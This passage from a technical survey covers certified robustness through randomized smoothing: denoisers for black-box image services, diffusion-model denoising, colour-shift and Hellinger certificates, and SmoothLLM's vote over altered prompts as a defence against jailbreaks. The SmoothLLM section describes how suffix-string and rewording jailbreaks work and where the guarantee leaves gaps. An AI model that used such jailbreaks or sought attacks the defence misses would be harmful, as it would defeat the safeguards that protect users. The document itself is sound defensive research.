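An ordinary classifier has never trained on noisy photographs, so its answers on them scatter over many classes, and often no label gets more than half the votes. Salman and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 trained without noise. At the noise level that gave its best result for radius 0.5, the smoothed network labelled only 12% of photographs correctly.

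Since the theorem assumes nothing about the function that casts the votes, this function can be a denoiser $D$ followed by the service $f$:

$$g(x) = \text{the label } c \text{ with the largest } \Pr\big(f(D(x+\varepsilon))=c\big).$$

The radius formula stays the same. Rounding or compressing the image before upload does not invalidate the guarantee, because these steps also count as part of the function.

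The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, which the user adds and whose distribution the user knows exactly. The vote protects against the attacker. Several earlier defences were instead designed to remove the attacker's changes, and stronger attacks broke them. A poor denoiser leads to smaller radii or more abstentions, but not to false certificates.

The simplest way to train a denoiser is to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original image. But an image can be close to the original pixel by pixel and still lack the details a classifier relies on. Salman and colleagues therefore added a second objective, which they call stability. It penalises the denoiser when the classifier's answer on the cleaned image differs from its answer $c(x)$ on the original. If $F_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, the penalty is the average of

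$$-\log F_{c(x)}\big(D(x+\varepsilon)\big).$$

Reducing this penalty requires gradients through the classifier, which a black-box user does not have. The user can instead train the denoiser on surrogate classifiers whose weights are available. Salman and colleagues used a ResNet-18 or a ResNet-34, smaller networks of the same family, as the surrogate for a ResNet-50 that they treated as a black box. Either one gave roughly the same certified accuracy. The denoiser's output had strange artefacts, yet it led to better certificates than the cleaner-looking output of a denoiser trained on pixel differences alone.

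The table gives certified accuracy for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 10,000 noisy copies per photograph and the best noise level for each radius. The last column is for a network trained on noisy images.

| Radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, black-box access | Denoiser, white-box access | Trained on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
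| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

At radius 0.5, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 31% without access to the classifier's weights. With access, it would have reached 33%. Training the classifier itself on noise gave 52%, so leaving the classifier unchanged lowers certified accuracy more than lacking access to its weights does.

The gap between black-box and white-box access may not be this small elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained through the actual classifier certified 41% of images at radius 0.5, while one trained on surrogates certified 20%, even though Salman and colleagues used up to 14 of them. The ImageNet surrogates were also closely related to their target and trained on the same photographs. A commercial service may differ much more from any model the user can download.

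### The test on four commercial services

Salman and colleagues then tried the method on Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai. Each service returns labels ranked by confidence, and the researchers took the top label as its answer. They chose 100 random photographs from ImageNet's validation set and sent 100 noisy copies of each, with $\sigma = 0.25$. They compared three set-ups: no denoiser, a denoiser trained on pixel differences, and denoisers fine-tuned for stability on a ResNet-18, ResNet-34 or ResNet-50.

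All four services did better with either kind of denoiser than without one, and the stability-trained denoisers were generally better, although they had not been trained on the services themselves. Salman and colleagues published these results as curves, without exact figures. For each service, they plotted the best of the three stability-trained denoisers, chosen after seeing the results, which makes the curves slightly optimistic. With only 100 photographs, each accuracy also has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

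The small number of queries limits the result more. Even if all 100 copies get the same label, the largest certifiable radius at $\sigma = 0.25$ is 0.375, so the experiment could not certify anything at radius 0.5. Salman and colleagues stopped at 100 queries to save money. When they sent 1,000 copies per photograph to Azure, certified accuracy rose, as the formula predicts.

Certified accuracy is also harder to interpret here than for the ResNet-50, because a general tagging service has its own set of labels, and a broad label such as "animal" may be easier to keep stable than one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Still, the experiment shows that the method works on a service whose model is secret, using about 10,000 queries for each service and denoiser.

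### Diffusion models as ready-made denoisers

Training a denoiser takes time and expertise. Salman and colleagues needed about nine hours on four data-centre graphics cards to train the basic ImageNet denoiser, and another 36 to 42 hours for the stability objective. They also trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoided this step by using a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to recover pictures from noise.

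The only difficulty is that the two methods add noise in slightly different ways. At step $t$ of its schedule, a diffusion model expects an image that someone has dimmed a little and then mixed with standard normal noise $z$:

$$\sqrt{s_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-s_t}\,z.$$

Smoothing produces $x + \sigma z$. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{s_t}$ gives the same kind of image, provided that

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-s_t}{s_t}.$$

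The user finds the step where this equation holds, rescales the noisy image, runs the diffusion model once and sends the result to the classifier.

A diffusion model normally generates a picture in many steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one. Carlini and colleagues found that a single step works better for cleaning images before classification. It returns a blurry but mostly faithful image, whereas many steps return a sharp one with invented details, which can change the class. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoided much of this problem. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 1$, it raised one classifier's accuracy on cleaned images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it took 35 runs of the diffusion model per image instead of one.

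Diffusion models also remove noise better than denoisers trained for a single noise level, apparently because they train on many levels. Carlini and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ and tested it at that level. A classifier correctly labelled 60.1% of the images it cleaned, compared with 72.3% of those cleaned by a diffusion model trained on the full range.

On ImageNet they combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with BEiT, an image classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean photographs, and retrained neither. Using 10,000 noisy copies of each photograph, they got the following results:

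| Radius | Certified at $\sigma = 0.25$ | Certified at $\sigma = 0.5$ | Certified at $\sigma = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.8% | 77.1% | 60.0% |
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 50.0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 54.3% | 42.0% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 38.1% | 35.5% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 0% | 0% | 13.1% |

The 71.1% at radius 0.5 was 14 percentage points above the best earlier result by any method, including those that train the classifier on noise. At radius 3.0, the best noise-trained network did better, with 23.4% against 13.1%. Carlini and colleagues suspect that a diffusion model given a very noisy image generates content from other classes.

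The rise from Salman's 31% to 71.1% is due to the classifier as well as the denoiser, since BEiT is a much stronger classifier than a ResNet-50. When Carlini and colleagues kept the denoiser fixed and changed the classifier on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 55.7% to 63.0%.

The 67.8% certified accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$ and radius 0.5 is well above the 51.6% that Zargarbashi and colleagues found with a similar pipeline. Because results from similar pipelines can differ this much, measuring certified accuracy on one's own images is more reliable than using a published figure.

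Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain what the denoiser gets wrong. The diffusion model estimates the noise $z$ as $\hat z$ and subtracts it, which leaves

$$\hat x = x + \sigma\,(z - \hat z).$$

The classifier therefore receives the original image plus the estimation error multiplied by $\sigma$. The cleaned images differ slightly from the ones it trained on, and the difference grows with the noise level. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tuned a BEiT classifier on cleaned images, choosing the noise that made them hardest to classify. On 100 ImageNet photographs, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 74%, compared with 68% after ordinary fine-tuning on cleaned images and 62% without fine-tuning. At radius 1.5, the three figures were 56%, 49% and 40%. The 74% is the highest result at radius 0.5 among these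 methods, but someone who can only query the model cannot use this approach, because fine-tuning changes the weights.

A black-box user can improve the denoising instead. *DensePure* (2022) denoises each noisy copy several times, taking many steps each time, then classifies the results and takes a vote. Its certified accuracy was higher than Carlini's in nearly every setting on both benchmarks. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that using five votes per noisy copy instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images. With five votes, 10,000 queries also become 50,000.

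All of these experiments used denoisers trained on the same kind of images as the test set. The clinic would need one trained on photographs of skin. A denoiser trained on images of animals and furniture might smooth away the irregular border of a melanoma on every copy, and the wrapped model would then return "benign" with a large, valid radius.

### SmoothLLM and the vote over altered prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful text its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks attach a string of odd characters to the request. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) found that when 10% of the characters in these strings were randomly replaced, fewer than 1% of the attacks still worked on two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2.

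The wrapper uses this fragility in four steps:

1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt and changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, at random. It alters the whole prompt, because it does not know whether an attack is present or where.
2. It sends all the copies to the model.
3. A judge, which may be a second language model, decides whether each response is harmful.
4. If more than half are harmful, the wrapper returns one of the harmful responses. Otherwise it returns one of the harmless ones.

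The wrapper needs only the generated text, so it works with any chatbot. Without it, one well-known attack of this kind succeeded in 98% of cases on Vicuna and about half of cases on Llama 2. With two copies per prompt and 10% of the characters replaced, the rates fell to 13.9% and 3.1%. With more than six copies, both fell below 1%.

To turn these observations into a guarantee, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack string is "k-unstable". This means that the attack fails whenever at least $k$ of the string's characters have changed and works whenever fewer have. Let $p$ be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. A tie counts in favour of the harmless responses, so the wrapper stops the attack with probability

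$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,p^{t}(1-p)^{N-t}.$$

It remains to find $p$, which under the assumption is the chance that at least $k$ changes land in the attack string. The wrapper picks the positions itself, so this chance follows from counting. If the prompt has $m$ characters, the attack string has $m_S$ of them and the wrapper alters $M$, then the number $X$ of altered characters inside the string has a hypergeometric distribution:

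$$\Pr(X=i) = \binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\bigg/\binom{m}{M}.$$

Robey and colleagues also correct for the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character.

### Which part of the guarantee is proved

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption and found that it does not hold. They attacked Llama 2 and Vicuna and counted how many attacks survived as the number of altered characters grew. The success rate did not drop to zero at any threshold. It fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the curve that fitted best was

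$$0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i} + 0.013,$$

where $i$ is the number of altered characters. On this curve, about 1.3% of attacks succeed however many characters the wrapper changes. Attacks that reword the request in ordinary language were more resistant still, because their effect depends on the meaning of the prompt and not on its exact spelling.

They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, which they call "(k, ε)-unstable". Here ε is a probability, not the noise of the earlier formulas. Once at least $k$ characters of the attack string have changed, the attack may still succeed, but with probability at most ε. This gives

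$$p \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)\,\Pr(X \ge k).$$

In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of attacks and accepts an ε of 0.05. The fitted curve is below 5% from six characters on, so $k = 6$. The prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 belong to the attack, and the wrapper alters 24. On average ten of the altered characters are in the attack string, and the probability that at least six are is 97.8%. This makes $p$ at least 0.929. They recommend ten copies, but by their formula two are enough, with a success probability of 99.5%. Ten copies would let through about one attack in 48,000.

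That last figure depends on a step that the proof does not justify. The formula needs a value of ε for the specific attack the wrapper faces, because it treats the copies of one prompt as independent trials with the same chance of failure. But the fitted curve is an average over many attack prompts. Suppose 5% of attacks survive any change of characters and the other 95% never do. The average success rate is then 5%, as in the example, but the vote is wrong for every attack that survives, so the wrapper would let through one attack in 20, however many copies it made.

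The parts of the guarantee have different kinds of support:

| Part of the guarantee | Support |
|---|---|
| How many changes land in an attack string of a given length | Proved by counting |
| How often the vote is right for a given $p$ | Proved from the binomial distribution |
| The values of $k$ and ε | Estimated from known attacks on particular models |
| Attacks on copies with fewer than $k$ changes | Counted as successful in the proved bound; estimated from the fitted curve in a tighter version |
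| Whether a response is harmful | Assumed, by trusting the judge |

The judge can also affect the measurements. Robey and colleagues found that when the wrapper altered many characters, the model often replied that the question consisted of unrelated words and symbols. They also found that several common judges count this reply as a jailbreak, so some of the 1.3% floor may be errors by the judge.

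The larger weakness is that the assumption is about the attack, which the attacker chooses. A certified radius for an image covers every change up to that size, even those designed by someone who knows the defence. SmoothLLM's certificate covers only attacks that random changes to characters usually break, so an attacker who knows this has a reason to look for others. Robey and colleagues tried attacks adapted to SmoothLLM and found them no stronger than ordinary ones, but testing particular attacks does not prove that no stronger one exists. Against a well-known rewording attack, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by about half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

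Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that they tested only models with seven billion parameters and that their fitted values may not carry over to other attacks or models. They advise users to refit the curve for their own model. Their result is best read as a forecast of how the wrapper will perform against attacks like those already measured.

### Text certificates that cover every attack

For tasks such as deciding whether a prompt is harmful, a true certificate is possible. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes one that deletes text at random instead of altering it. The classifier repeatedly receives a random selection of the prompt's tokens and votes on whether the prompt is safe. An attacker who has replaced $R$ tokens can influence only those votes in which at least one of the $R$ is in the selection. If the prompt has $n$ tokens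 and each selection keeps $j$ of them, the share of votes that the attacker cannot touch is

$$\binom{n-R}{j}\bigg/\binom{n}{j}.$$

Suppose a classifier returns "harmful" on 95% of the 20-token selections from a 200-token prompt. Changing five tokens affects at most 41% of the votes, so "harmful" keeps at least 54% and still wins. With six changed tokens, the guaranteed share falls to 48%, which is no longer a majority, so the certificate doesn't hold. The guarantee applies however the attack works, but its radius is only five tokens, and even this requires a classifier that recognises a harmful prompt from a tenth of its text.

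Published radii for text are about this size. For a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, Zargarbashi and colleagues report certified accuracy of 84.7% for one edited token, 60.3% for three and 14.5% for five. That classifier was trained on the same kind of random changes, which a customer of a closed service cannot arrange.

### What the user pays

The two main wrappers need very different numbers of queries, and both make the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. The table uses Carlini's pipeline at $\sigma = 0.25$, and SmoothLLM with 20 copies and 5% of the characters altered. PIQA is a benchmark of questions about everyday physical situations.

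| | Diffusion denoiser with BEiT | SmoothLLM with Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per input | 10,000 | 20 |
| Extra work for the user | Cleaning every noisy copy | Judging every response |
| Accuracy without the wrapper | 88.6% (ImageNet) | 76.7% (PIQA) |
| Accuracy with the wrapper | 82.8% | 70.3% |
| Attacks covered | Any change within the radius | Attacks that random character changes usually break |

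If the clinic's service charged $1 per thousand queries, certifying a photograph with 10,000 queries would cost $10, or $500 a day for fifty patients. The clinic could reduce this by certifying only a test set and labeling each patient's photograph from about 100 noisy copies. It would then know the wrapped model's certified accuracy on patients like those in the test set, but not the radius for each new photograph.

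The image wrapper also takes time on the user's hardware. Carlini and colleagues report that cleaning and classifying took 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, in batches of 32. They do not make clear whether this is the time for one noisy copy or for a whole batch. Processing 10,000 copies would take about four hours in the first case and eight minutes in the second. SmoothLLM can send all its copies at once, so the delay is roughly the time taken by the slowest response plus the time needed for judging. But a chatbot that normally displays its answer word by word would have to wait for the vote before showing anything.

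For text, the loss of accuracy depends mainly on how much of the prompt the wrapper alters. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports this for a classifier that takes both text and images. Randomly replacing 10% of the whole text reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.7%, and replacing 25% reduced it to 32.4%. When the 25% rate applied only to the tokens at the end, where the attacker was allowed to add text, accuracy was 94.9%. Limiting the replacement in this way works only if the user knows where an attack would be. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes changes that preserve the meaning of the prompt, since altering characters reduces ordinary performance too much. However, the counting argument behind SmoothLLM's formula does not apply to such changes.

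Robey and colleagues suggest another way to recover the lost accuracy. If the vote finds no jailbreak, the wrapper sends the original prompt to the model and returns that response. On an instruction-following benchmark, this version performed as well as the model without the wrapper. But the guarantee does not cover this version. An attack that works only when its characters are intact would fail on the altered copies, pass the vote and then reach the model unaltered. They report that this version resists attacks about as well as the original wrapper, which is hard to reconcile with the rule as they describe it.

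For the same reason, clinic staff who certify a photograph with the wrapped model cannot then use the label from a faster direct query to the service.

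## Certified accuracy when colour and brightness change

A new camera might make every photograph at the clinic slightly redder. The diagnosis stays the same, but the change is far too large for a certificate based on pixel distance. Adding 0.1 to every red value of a standard ImageNet photograph changes it by 22 in $\ell_2$ norm, while the largest certified radii in the previous sections are about 3. *TSS* (2020) gives this as the reason ordinary smoothing is infeasible for such changes. Kumar and colleagues (2022) measure the shift in units of colour instead of pixels, and they certify accuracy over a distribution instead of the label of each photograph. Their wrapper needs only labels and sends one query per photograph.

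### A bound on the loss of accuracy

The wrapped model makes one random change to the input, such as a random tint, and returns the base model's answer to the result, without taking a vote over several changes. $S(x)$ is the distribution of randomly changed versions of $x$, and $a(x,y)$ is the probability that the base model gives the correct label $y$ to a draw from $S(x)$. The wrapped model's accuracy on a distribution is the average of $a$ over that distribution.

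The theorem needs a distance $d$ between inputs, which determines the Wasserstein distance $W$ between distributions. Two examples with different labels count as infinitely far apart. It also needs a function $\psi$ that limits how much the random versions of two inputs can differ:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(S(x),S(x')\big) \le \psi\big(d(x,x')\big).$$

This function has to be increasing and concave, meaning that its slope never rises. Theorem 1 then states that for every target $Q$ with $W(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$,

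$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_P[a(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[a(x,y)]\,\big| \le \psi(\varepsilon).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest average shift that the certificate allows. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\psi(\varepsilon) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where erf is the error function, which statistical software can compute. With $\sigma=0.8$ and an average shift of 0.2, this is 0.099, so accuracy can fall by at most about 10 percentage points. The table gives the largest possible loss, in percentage points, for this noise level and for a much higher one that Kumar and colleagues also used.

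| Average shift | Loss at $\sigma = 0.8$ | Loss at $\sigma = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 24.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 46.8 | 4.0 |
| 2.0 | 78.9 | 8.0 |

To compute a certificate, the clinic draws labelled photographs from its own patients, tints each one at random and sends it to the service once. It counts the correct answers, computes a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the wrapped model's accuracy and subtracts $\psi(\varepsilon)$. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, the lower bound is about 88.3% with 95% confidence, and the certified accuracy is about 78% for any average shift up to 0.2 at $\sigma=0.8$. This takes 1,000 queries, a tenth of the number used in denoised smoothing for a single photograph. But the clinic gets no certificate for any individual patient, and the same photograph sent twice may get two different labels.

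The clinic picks a value of $\varepsilon$, and the bound holds for every target within that Wasserstein distance, so the clinic never has to compute the distance. The bound does not establish whether the new camera stays within $\varepsilon$.

### Why the bound holds for any base model

The proof has three steps.

1. **Pair the examples.** Take the cheapest plan for turning $P$ into $Q$. It matches source examples $(x,y)$ with target examples $(x',y')$ so that the average distance within pairs is at most $\varepsilon$. If any positive share of the pairs had different labels, the average would be infinite. So $y'=y$ in practically every pair, and the change in accuracy is the average of $a(x,y)-a(x',y)$ over the pairs.
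2. **Bound each pair.** The base model gives the label $y$ to some set of images. The number $a(x,y)$ is the probability that $S(x)$ lands in this set, and $a(x',y)$ is the same probability for $S(x')$. These two numbers cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between $S(x)$ and $S(x')$, which is at most $\psi(d(x,x'))$.
3. **Average over the pairs.** Jensen's inequality says that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. Since $\psi$ is also increasing,

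$$\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(d(x,x'))\big] \;\le\; \psi\big(\mathbb{E}[d(x,x')]\big) \;\le\; \psi(\varepsilon).$$

The base model matters only in the second step, through the set of images it labels correctly, and the argument works for any set. The random noise therefore replaces the network's Lipschitz constant, which other Wasserstein certificates need.

### Measuring a change of colour

Kumar and colleagues describe a colour shift by three numbers, $\theta = (\theta_R,\theta_G,\theta_B)$. They multiply the red, green and blue values of every pixel by $2^{\theta_R}$, $2^{\theta_G}$ and $2^{\theta_B}$, then divide the whole image by its largest value, so that the maximum is again 1. With $\theta=(1,-1,0)$, for example, red doubles and green halves before the division. The distance between two photographs is the norm of the smallest $\theta$ that turns one into the other, or infinity if none does.

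The division cancels any factor that all three colours share, so the distance depends only on their balance. A distance of 0.2 means making red about 18% stronger relative to green and blue. The 10-point limit therefore covers a camera that does this to every photograph. It also covers one that makes red 40% stronger in half of the photographs and leaves the rest unchanged, because the average distance is the same.

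The wrapped model draws three normal random numbers $\eta$ and applies them as a further colour shift. For the proof to work, shifts have to compose additively. If $T(x,\theta)$ is the shifted image, then

$$T\big(T(x,\theta),\eta\big) = T(x,\theta+\eta).$$

Randomly tinting a photograph from the new camera is therefore the same as applying the random tint $\theta+\eta$ to the original. The two sets of random versions differ only in whether the noise is centred at 0 or at $\theta$, so their total variation distance is at most that between two three-dimensional Gaussians with these centres. This bound does not depend on the number of pixels, so it avoids the dimension problem of pixel noise.

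Many ordinary edits fail this test. If the software capped values at 1 instead of dividing, doubling a red value of 0.6 would give 1 rather than 1.2. Halving it would then give 0.5 instead of the original 0.6, even though the two shifts add up to zero.

For brightness and saturation, Kumar and colleagues add a multiple of the image's mean to every pixel's value and again divide by the largest result. The noise for each is uniform between 0 and a limit $b$, and the bound is $\psi(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon/b$, capped at 1. With $b=12$, the highest noise level in their comparison, an average shift of 1.2 lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. They prove additive composition only for non-negative shifts. A photograph taken in dimmer light, with every brightness value halved and the saturation unchanged, is generally outside the certified set.

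### Results on CIFAR-10

Kumar and colleagues tested a ResNet-110, a deeper network than the ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10. They trained it on images with the same kind of random shifts that the wrapper adds. Certifying it with 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds on one graphics card. *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023), a revised version of the paper, adds tests on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and reports similar trends.

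CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so 100,000 samples must reuse images with fresh noise. Strictly, the 99.9% confidence then applies only to accuracy on those images, not on similar images in general. At 88% accuracy, the margin of error is about one percentage point for 10,000 independent images and 0.3 points for 100,000, so the difference is small.

They also compared the certified accuracy with the measured accuracy of unwrapped networks under random shifts. The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of a network trained without noise. An unwrapped network trained with noise was somewhat more accurate than the certified level, though the two were close for small shifts. These measurements reflect typical shifts, and the worst shifts of the same size could lower the unwrapped networks' accuracy further.

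The guarantee for hue does not depend on the size of the shift. The wrapper rotates the hue of all pixels by the same random angle, drawn uniformly from the full colour wheel. If the new camera has already rotated the hue, adding this random angle gives exactly the same distribution as it would without the camera's rotation. So $\psi=0$, and the best certified accuracy was 87.9% for any hue shift. A wrapper that keeps one random colour channel and blanks the other two gives the same kind of guarantee for colour shifts, with 87.1% certified accuracy.

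The colour-shift curve in their comparison, with $\sigma=10$, comes close to this second wrapper. At that noise level, a random tint typically makes the strongest channel several hundred times brighter than the next. A model can therefore achieve the small losses in the right-hand column of the table above only if it can classify images from little more than one colour.

The user can remove any colour shift of this kind exactly, without noise, by rescaling each channel so that its largest value is 1. The base model then receives the same image before and after the shift, so the label cannot change for any photograph. The rescaling also keeps all three channels. Randomisation is useful mainly where no such correction exists, as with an attacker's changes to individual pixels.

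### Attackers with an average budget

The theorem also holds with ordinary $\ell_2$ pixel distance and Gaussian pixel noise. In that setting, it covers an attacker who can change some images more than others, as long as the average change stays within a limit. Suppose half of the clinic's photographs change label after a change of 0.1 and the other half after 0.9. An attacker limited to 0.5 per photograph can flip the labels of only the first half, while one limited to 0.5 on average can flip them all.

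Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, also explain the advantage this way. The attacker makes small changes to images near a decision boundary, which allows larger changes to those further away. The effect can be very large. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) reports results for a network with 73.9% accuracy on unaltered images from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. When the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels, accuracy was 39.4%. When the limit of 8 levels applied only to the average, across all images, of the largest change in each image, accuracy was 1.9%.

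Kumar and colleagues built such an attacker by finding the smallest successful change for each image and attacking only the images where that change was within a set threshold. Under this attack, an undefended model's accuracy was well below the wrapped model's certified accuracy. This is again because $\psi$ is concave. At $\sigma=0.8$, shifting every image by 0.2 can lower accuracy by at most 9.9 points. Shifting one image in ten by 2.0 gives the same average change but can lower accuracy by at most 7.9 points. The average change still has to be small for the guarantee to be useful, because an average change of $\sigma$ already allows a loss of 38 points.

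Other work on these attackers requires access to the model's weights. Bai and colleagues use the model's gradients to estimate accuracy under attack, and they call the result a certified bound. But it is a first-order approximation that omits an error, which vanishes as the budget shrinks, so it does not guarantee accuracy at any particular budget. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) describes a way to train networks against such attackers but gives no certificate.

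The theorem bounds the difference in both directions, so a buyer can use accuracy on altered data to bound accuracy on clean data. Kumar and colleagues consider a seller who supplies a worthless classifier with a validation set on which it performs well. If the seller altered the validation images by at most $\varepsilon$ on average, the wrapped model's accuracy on clean images is at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$ lower than on the altered ones. This assumes the seller altered each image independently. In the experiments, the noise substantially reduced overall accuracy.

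### When the certificate does not apply

Two different pictures are usually infinitely far apart under the colour distance, because no tint turns one into the other. The theorem therefore gives a bound only if the target contains the same mix of pictures as the source, with only their colours changed. If the share of melanomas rises by one percentage point, some probability has to move between labels, so the distance becomes infinite and there is no bound. The same happens if the camera cuts off bright values or, strictly speaking, even if the tinted image is rounded to whole brightness levels when it is saved.

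A user who can put an upper bound on the share of unreachable photographs still gets a guarantee. If that share is at most $q$ and the remaining photographs are within an average shift of $\varepsilon$, accuracy is at least $1-q$ times the certified accuracy for $\varepsilon$. With 5% unreachable, the clinic's guaranteed accuracy would fall from 78% to 74%.

The shift must also leave the correct label unchanged, but colour can be a sign of disease. A wrapper that rotates hue at random would hide that sign from the base model. The guarantee would still hold, but the certified accuracy might be low.

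The noise causes a more general problem for customers of a closed service, because Kumar and colleagues trained their networks to tolerate it, but a rented model probably does not tolerate it. The brightness wrapper with $b=12$ can add up to 4,095 times the mean brightness before scaling the image back, which greatly compresses its contrast. If the service accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 levels per colour, rounding would erase much of the picture.

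### Blur, pixelation and changes described in words

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such fixed distances may not suit more complicated shifts, such as changes in weather or facial expression. Later certificates cover some complex changes, but each applies to only one image. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) certifies smoothed classifiers against blur, translation, gamma correction (a non-linear change of brightness) and combinations of these. Such certificates need only the model's outputs on transformed images.

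Pixelation and zoom blur are harder because they do not compose: pixelating an image twice with different block sizes is not the same as pixelating it once. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a second network to imitate the transformation. It encodes the image and the strength of the transformation separately, adds the two codes and turns the sum back into an image. Adding noise to that sum as well as to the strength restores enough of the missing structure for a proof. The certified radius has the same form as Cohen and colleagues' formula,

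$$R = \frac{1}{2M}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $M$ depends on the imitating network and the noise, but not on the classifier. The method therefore works with query access, provided the user can train the imitator. Its errors reduce the radius in proportion to their size, so a valid certificate needs a limit on the error for the photograph in question, and good average performance does not supply one.

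On CIFAR-10, Hao and colleagues certified 45.3% of images against pixelation, 44.6% against zoom blur and 25.0% against defocus blur, while the earlier methods they compared could certify none. An attack designed to break the defence left 25.5% accuracy under defocus blur, so the 25.0% guarantee is close to the highest possible for this model. They, too, trained the classifier themselves.

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, let the user describe the change in words. They work with models such as CLIP, which turn images and text into vectors of length 1 in a shared space. Such a model labels an image with the class whose text vector has the largest inner product with the image's vector. Two prompts, for example "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", define a plane in this space. Yang and colleagues rotate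 the part of the image vector that lies in the plane by an angle $\varphi$ and leave the rest unchanged. The lead of one class over another is then

$$A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

with constants that follow from the vectors. Solving for the angles where this is zero shows exactly where the label can change. For one picture of a gyoza, the label stayed the same for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then became "samosa".

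This calculation needs no noise, confidence level or extra images, but it needs the image and text vectors, which a service that returns only labels does not supply. The proof is about vectors, so applying it to photographs of real triangular gyozas requires assuming that their vectors lie close to the calculated path. Yang and colleagues extend the certificate to all vectors within a given distance of the path, but the user has to choose that distance, and they did not measure how far the vectors of real images lie from the path.

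Yang and colleagues compared the path with sequences of real photographs by calculating the share of each over which the label stayed the same. For aircraft seen from different angles, the shares differed by 27 percentage points on average. In several other tests the shares were identical, but this can happen simply because the label never changed along the sequence. The test is also not fully independent, because they used the vision-language model itself to order the photographs.

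## Certified accuracy under any shift of bounded Hellinger distance

The colour certificate gives no bound if the share of melanomas among the clinic's patients changes. The certificate of Weber and colleagues does, because it bounds a model's average loss on every target within a chosen Hellinger distance $\rho$ of the source. Suppose melanomas rise from 10% to 11% of cases while each class looks the same as before. The distance is then 0.012, and a model that was wrong on 10% of the source is wrong on at most 11.0% of the target.

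The method needs no added noise, and the guarantee applies to the base model itself. The clinic sends each labelled photograph from its own patients to the service once. But a new camera that tints every photograph can put the target at a Hellinger distance of 1, where the certificate guarantees nothing. The two certificates therefore cover largely different shifts.

### The bound and its proof

Let $\ell$ be a loss between 0 and $M$, and let $E$ and $V$ be its mean and variance on the source $P$. The theorem states that for every $Q$ with $H(P,Q)\le\rho$,

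$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; E + 2C_\rho\sqrt{V} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)\left[M - E - \frac{V}{M-E}\right],$$

where $C_\rho = (1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}$. It requires that

$$\rho^2 \le 1 - \left[1+\frac{(M-E)^2}{V}\right]^{-1/2}.$$

The model affects the bound only through $E$ and $V$, so it can be any function.

The proof treats distributions as vectors, an idea that Weber and colleagues took from quantum chemistry. For a finite list of outcomes $z$, let $u$ be the vector with entries $\sqrt{p(z)}$ and $v$ the vector with entries $\sqrt{q(z)}$. Both have length 1, because probabilities add up to 1. Their inner product is

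$$a = \sum_z \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} = 1 - H(P,Q)^2.$$

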